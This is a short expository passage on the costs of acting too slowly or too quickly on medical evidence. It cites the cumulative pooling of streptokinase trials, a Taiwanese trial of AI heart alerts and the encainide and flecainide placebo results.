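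Slow use of existing evidence also leads to avoidable deaths. Lau and colleagues (1992) pooled the trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots behind heart attacks, in order of publication. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had already shown that it reduced deaths. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with another 34,542 patients, many of whom did not get the drug, and the result barely changed. The problem was that nobody had combined the early results, not that the standard of proof was too high.

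The Taiwanese trial of heart alerts is the best evidence that delaying diagnostic AI can kill patients. If its result is right, hospitals without the alerts lose about one patient in 140 whom they could have saved, an estimate we have only because someone ran the trial. This is a strong reason to repeat the trial quickly, and perhaps to use the alerts in the meantime, since they cost little and a doctor checks each one.

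In the 1980s, doctors also acted too soon when they gave heart attack survivors drugs such as encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. When researchers later tested the two drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.
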